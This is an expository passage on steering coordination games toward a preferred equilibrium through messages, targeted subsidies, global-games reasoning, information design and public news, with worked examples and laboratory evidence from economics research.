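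People must also understand a message the same way. Duffy and Fisher (2005) ran laboratory markets with two possible equilibrium prices and made public announcements that had no bearing on what the goods were worth. The announcements could determine which price emerged, but only if traders agreed on what they meant. The announcements also worked better when traders submitted all their bids at once than when everyone could watch bids arrive. So the wording of a message matters more in practice than the theory of correlated equilibrium suggests.

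In *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (2007), Brandts and Cooper returned to firms trapped at low effort and gave each a manager who could raise the bonus or write to the employees. Messages got firms out of the trap more effectively than higher bonuses did. The best messages asked for a specific high effort, pointed out that everyone would gain from it, and implied that the employees were well paid.

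In the experiment by Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, letting one player suggest an effort level while the bonus stayed low had no lasting effect. A manager who can explain a request and raise the bonus to support it gives each employee more reason to expect the others to comply.

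## Steering players who are unsure of the payoffs

The stag hunters in earlier examples knew the payoff from a joint hunt and were unsure only about what the others would do. Investors, depositors and firms usually have to estimate the payoffs too, and their private estimates differ. Small differences can eliminate all but one equilibrium, which helps the steerer because a modest subsidy or a well-chosen message may then determine which one remains.

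In a global game, chance picks the payoffs and each player sees them with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that in games with two players and two actions, rational players must take the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink to zero.

### How small errors remove an equilibrium

Morris and Shin (2000) explain the argument in *Global Games* with an investment game. Investing pays θ if both players invest and θ − 1 if only one does. Staying out pays 0. If both players knew θ, they would invest when it was above 1 and stay out when it was below 0. When it was between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out would be equilibria.

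Now suppose each player sees θ plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and had no idea of θ beforehand. A player with an estimate of x expects investing to pay

x − (chance that the other player stays out).

A player whose estimate is below 0 stays out whatever the other player does. A player with an estimate of 0.1 can work this out, and the other player's estimate is below 0 about 24% of the time. Investing therefore pays at most 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14, so the player with 0.1 stays out too. The same calculation rules out investing at any estimate below 0.148. Once both players know that, it rules out investing below 0.245, and so on. The same reasoning works downwards from 1, where investing is better whatever the other player does.

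| Step | Nobody invests below | Everybody invests above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two columns meet at 1/2 because a player at the cutoff thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the expected gain from investing is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. With smaller errors, the cutoff is still 1/2, but it takes more steps to reach. The players therefore miss every opportunity between 0 and 1/2, although both would gain if they both invested.

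Few people would reason through so many steps, but Morris and Shin point out that a player can reach the same answer by assuming that the share of others who invest is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. This works with any number of players, because a player can't tell from their own estimate whether most others have a higher or a lower one.

The shortcut also works for the stag hunt. Suppose the hunters have to estimate the value V of a joint hunt, Hare is still worth 3, and a stag is occasionally lame, so that one hunter can catch it alone. (Without that chance, always hunting Hare would remain an equilibrium.) If their estimation errors are small, the hunters choose Stag only if V/2 is above 3, so they ignore any healthy stag worth less than 6, including the usual one worth 4, and hunt Hare instead.

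### Whom to subsidise

A subsidy of slightly more than 1 to each hunter changes that, because a hunter with an even chance of a partner then expects more than 2 + 1 = 3 from Stag. The subsidies total about 2, compared with 3 for open divide and conquer. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) derives subsidies of this kind for a wider class of games. They make the target the only equilibrium and give identical players identical amounts.

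When players differ, the steerer has to decide where its money does most good. Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, study a project that succeeds if enough players invest. Some players have more influence on success than others. Let total influence be 1, and let the project need a share 1 − θ of it, so that a higher θ means an easier project. A member of group g pays a cost c to invest and gets a benefit b if the project succeeds. When the players' errors are tiny, they all invest if θ is above

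θ* = Σ over groups of (group's share of influence) × c/b.

The formula follows from what players believe at their cutoffs. A player at the cutoff is indifferent about investing, so a member of group g must believe there that the project will succeed with probability c/b. Some groups are more optimistic than others, but when their beliefs are averaged with weights for influence, every level of total investment is equally likely. The project needs total investment of at least 1 − θ* to succeed, so its probability of success under this average belief is θ*.

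Suppose 50 exporters and 50 local firms can each invest at a cost of 1. An exporter gains 2 from success and a local firm gains 4. The exporters are larger and have 60% of the influence. Then

θ* = 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.4,

so the firms carry out projects that need up to 60% of total influence. The steerer wants to raise this to 70%, which means lowering θ* to 0.3.

| Firms subsidised | Subsidy each | Total |
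|---|---|---|
| Exporters | 0.33 | 16.7 |
| Local firms | 1 | 50 |

Sákovics and Steiner prove that the steerer should start with the players who have the most influence relative to their own benefit from success. Here those are the exporters, even though each local firm needs only a 25% chance of success to invest. The exporters depend less on the project, so they are harder to persuade indirectly. The local firms gain a lot from success, so once the exporters are more likely to invest, the local firms become more likely to invest too, without being paid.

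Shopping centres seem to follow this rule. Sákovics and Steiner cite evidence that department stores get large rent discounts. These stores draw customers to the other shops, while their own sales depend little on the size of the centre. In a dynamic version of the problem, Guimaraes and Jardanovski (*Who matters in dynamic coordination problems?*) find that the best subsidy doesn't depend on how often each type of player can revise its decision.

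A steerer can save more by letting players choose whether to take part. Shen and Zou (2016), in *Intervention with Screening in Global Games*, propose a programme that only players with middling estimates of the payoffs join. Optimists don't need it, and pessimists don't think it is worth joining.

An insurance policy in the investment game has the same effect. For a premium of 0.3, the steerer pays 1 to anyone who invests alone. Investing with insurance then pays x − 0.3 for certain, so the cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3. With errors of 0.1, only players with estimates between 0.3 and about 0.37 buy the policy. Players with higher estimates are confident enough that they won't be investing alone to go without it. The steerer loses at most 0.2 per policy on average, and hardly anyone buys one as the errors shrink.

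### Choosing what to tell the players

A steerer that knows more about the payoffs than the players can also steer by choosing what to reveal. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) studies what such a steerer can achieve if it expects the players to end up in the worst equilibrium its messages allow.

In their example, a project is equally likely to be good or bad. Staying out pays 0, and investing pays as follows.

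| | Bad project | Good project |
|---|---|---|
| First player invests alone | −7 | 2 |
| First player invests with the second | −4 | 5 |
| Second player invests alone | −8 | 1 |
| Second player invests with the first | −5 | 4 |

The steerer wants as much investment as possible. It commits to a rule for what it will tell each player, and then learns which kind of project it is.

An optimistic steerer would always tell the first player to invest. It would tell the second to invest whenever the project is good and 80% of the time when it is bad. If each player expects the other to obey, both obey, and an average of 1.9 players invest. But if the first player expects the second not to invest, the first player's average payoff from investing is −2.5, so nobody investing is also an equilibrium.

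To rule it out, the steerer needs a stricter test than ordinary obedience. Morris and colleagues call this test sequential obedience. The steerer would call the players one by one in a random order and ask each to invest, without telling them their place in the order. Each must want to invest even if only the players called earlier do so.

Suppose the steerer calls both players whenever the project is good and half the time when it is bad. A player who gets a call then thinks the project is good with probability 2/3. For the first player, investing pays −1 alone and 2 in company. For the second, it pays −2 alone and 1 in company. Let the steerer call the first player first two thirds of the time:

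- First player: 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0.
- Second player: 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0.

Both players are exactly indifferent between investing and not investing. If the steerer calls them slightly less often when the project is bad, both strictly prefer to invest, and close to 1.5 players invest on average. With a public announcement, the average would be below 1.29, because the announcement would have to make the first player willing to invest alone, which requires a 7/9 chance that the project is good.

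Instead of using an actual queue, the steerer can send each player a secret number, much as the firm with two workers hid who was the leader. It sends the lowest numbers only when the project is good, so a player who gets one invests whatever the other does. A player with a slightly higher number can count on that and so invests too, and the same reasoning applies to higher numbers. The message "invest" alone would not be enough. *What it is to Obey* (2026) proves that when players are unsure of the payoffs, a steerer can safely use only direct recommendations in every game only if it assumes that players will play its preferred equilibrium.

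Morris and colleagues prove that a plan can succeed in the worst equilibrium only if it satisfies both sequential obedience and ordinary obedience. The two conditions are also essentially sufficient if some state, like the good project here, makes investing dominant for everyone. If the players aren't too different, the best plan has either all of them invest or none. Under the optimistic plan, by contrast, the first player invested alone in a bad project 10% of the time.

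The stag hunt fails the stricter test. When both hunters know that a joint hunt pays 4, each would obey "Stag" if they expected the other to. But a hunter who is called first in half of cases would average only 2 from Stag, so information alone can't make hunting stag together the only equilibrium. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) gives a similar case with three agents.

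The steerer can make up the difference with money, and the same condition gives the amount needed. In the earlier team of two, a worker who is equally likely to be called first or second needs a bonus of at least 2.67, the amount the firm nearly always paid when it kept ranks secret. Morris and colleagues therefore describe sequential obedience as a random version of divide and conquer.

### Stress tests and information held in reserve

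Bank regulators face this problem when they decide how much of a stress test to publish. Suppose 30% of banks survive even if all their investors leave, 50% survive only if the investors stay, and 20% fail regardless. An investor who stays gains 1 if the bank survives and loses 1 if it fails, while one who leaves gets 0.

If the regulator publishes everything, investors may run on all the vulnerable banks, and only the strong 30% survive. If it publishes nothing, an investor who stays while everyone else leaves has an expected payoff of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so a run is still possible. The regulator can instead give a "pass" to all the strong banks and to a slightly smaller number of vulnerable ones, chosen at random. An investor in a bank that passes expects to gain by staying even if everybody else leaves, so nobody runs on these banks, and nearly 60% of all banks survive. Passing every vulnerable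 bank as well would save more banks if investors stayed, but a run would be possible.

Real investors also have their own information before they see the result. Inostroza and Pavan studied this case in games where a regime, such as a bank or a currency peg, either survives or collapses. According to Morris and colleagues, Inostroza and Pavan showed that the steerer loses nothing by choosing a policy that leads all players to do the same thing.

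A steerer who can react over time may be able to get its best equilibrium. *Informational Puts* (2024) studies players who act over time and can see how play develops. The steerer plans to release further information only if the players stray from the target. Like a promise to insure lone stag hunters, the plan works without the steerer having to carry it out. In the two-action games the paper covers, the plan makes the target the only equilibrium unless the target action is strictly dominated.

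### When an intervention reveals too much

Sákovics and Steiner assume that the steerer has no private information about the project. If the steerer does, players may read its subsidy as bad news about the project.

Suppose a joint stag hunt is worth 8 in good years and 4 in poor ones, and only the steerer knows which kind of year it is. Hunters who consider both equally likely value the hunt at 6, so Stag is worth half of that, 3, the same as Hare. A subsidy of 0.5 for Stag should be enough to make them choose it. But if the steerer pays the subsidy only in poor years, the hunters learn that the hunt is worth 4. Stag is then worth only 2.5, including the subsidy, and they hunt Hare. The steerer can avoid this by committing to the subsidy before it knows what kind of year it is, or by paying more than 1 in poor years.

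Interventions can also bring back several equilibria. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006) analysed this in models of policymakers defending a regime. For example, a central bank can raise interest rates to protect its currency. A very strong currency doesn't need the increase, and a very weak one would collapse anyway, so an increase suggests to traders that the currency is somewhere in between. If traders ignore increases, the bank has no reason to make one. If they back off only when rates reach a certain level, such as 5% or 8%, the bank has to raise rates to that level to deter them. Any of these expectations can be self-fulfilling, so the bank can get stuck with an expensive policy. *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2013) shows that some predictions hold in every equilibrium of such games.

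*Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021) finds that a game again has several equilibria whenever players see one another's actions precisely enough. A steerer who publishes a live count of how many players have joined may therefore make the outcome less certain.

### How much public news to give

Public news also weakens the argument for a single equilibrium, because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. Morris and Shin calculate when this happens. If public news about θ has a standard deviation of τ and each private estimate has one of σ, the investment game has a single equilibrium for every possible piece of news exactly when

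(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

When private errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, news with a standard deviation below about 0.17 can violate this condition, even when the news is less accurate than each player's own estimate. For example, if the news puts θ at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, players invest in one equilibrium whenever their updated estimate is above 0.07, and in another only when it is above 0.93.

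Less precise public news leaves a single equilibrium but still influences players more than its accuracy justifies. When the news has a standard deviation of 0.25, a 0.01 fall in the news lowers a player's updated estimate as much as a 0.0016 fall in their private estimate. But near the cutoff, the private estimate would have to rise by 0.012, about seven times as much, to keep the player indifferent after that fall in the news, because the player also expects others to become more cautious.

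In 2002, Morris and Shin argued that public news can do harm. In their model, players want to be close to the truth and to one another. Suppose they care three times as much about being close to one another as about being close to the truth, and each private estimate has an error variance of 1.

| Error variance of the news | Weight players give it | Average squared distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
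| No news | 0% | 1 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 67% | 1 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 |

Inaccurate news makes players less accurate than they would be without it, because they give it 50% of the weight when its accuracy justifies only 20%. But Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that news at least as accurate as the players' own estimates always leaves them better off than no news. A central bank with good forecasts should therefore usually publish them.

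The model also assumes that the benefits of acting like others cancel out across society, so welfare depends only on how close actions are to the truth. In a stag hunt, matching benefits everyone, so the case for public news is stronger if the news leads players to the better equilibrium.

### Public and private information in the laboratory

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared the two kinds of information directly. Students in groups of 15 chose between a safe action that paid 20 or 50 and a risky one that paid Y if enough of them chose it, and nothing otherwise. The experimenters drew Y at random between 10 and 90. The higher Y was, the fewer players had to choose the risky action for it to pay. Under the stricter requirement, nine players had to choose it at Y = 44 and only four at Y = 64.

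In some sessions everyone saw Y, while in others each player saw a private number within 10 of Y. The table shows Heinemann's estimates, from *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, of the value above which players typically took the risky action. The efficient threshold is the lowest value at which everyone gains if all take the risky action.

| Safe pay and hurdle | Efficient threshold | Predicted with private numbers | Observed, public | Observed, private |
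|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, easier | 20 | 32.4 | 26.7 | 29.7 |
| 20, harder | 20 | 41.8 | 37.6 | 41.8 |
| 50, easier | 50 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 55.3 |
| 50, harder | 50 | 66.0 | 53.2 | 54.0 |

The theory predicted most of the changes. Players became more cautious when the safe action paid more. When it paid 20, they also became more cautious if the risky action needed more people to succeed. When it paid 50, needing more people made little difference, although the theory predicted that the threshold would rise by about 5. Players were usually bolder than predicted, especially when the safe action paid 50. Even in two sessions that lasted 40 rounds, play didn't converge to the predicted threshold. Heinemann notes that players in these sessions all profited from being bolder than they would be in equilibrium.

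Public information didn't make behaviour less predictable, although the theory allows several equilibria in that case. It lowered the thresholds for taking the risky action by about 3.6, after controlling for other differences between sessions. This is a modest reason to inform players publicly if the steerer wants them to take that action, such as joining a new standard, and to avoid doing so if the steerer wants to prevent it, as a central bank does with an attack on its currency.

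When everyone saw Y, players chose as if they believed that each other player would take the risky action with a probability of about two thirds. Such a belief seems more realistic than a long chain of reasoning, and the result suggests that a steerer can estimate what players expect of one another instead of deriving it from theory. A follow-up, *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (2009), found that a player facing the choices people actually made would do well to follow the global-game prediction for tiny errors.

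Other evidence is less favourable to public information. In *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001) describe an experiment in which Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter found no significant difference between public and private information. In both cases, players converged to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which also had the better worst-case payoff.

In one part of the experiment by Heinemann and colleagues, the order of the tasks made more difference than the kind of information. When the safe action paid 20, groups that had first played with a safe payoff of 50 had thresholds about 5 lower than groups that started at 20. With the higher safe payoff, players took the risky action only at high values of Y, where it needed fewer people to succeed, and they coordinated close to the efficient threshold. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that this made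 players trust the group more. A steerer may therefore do well to start a new group on a task that needs only a few of its members to succeed.
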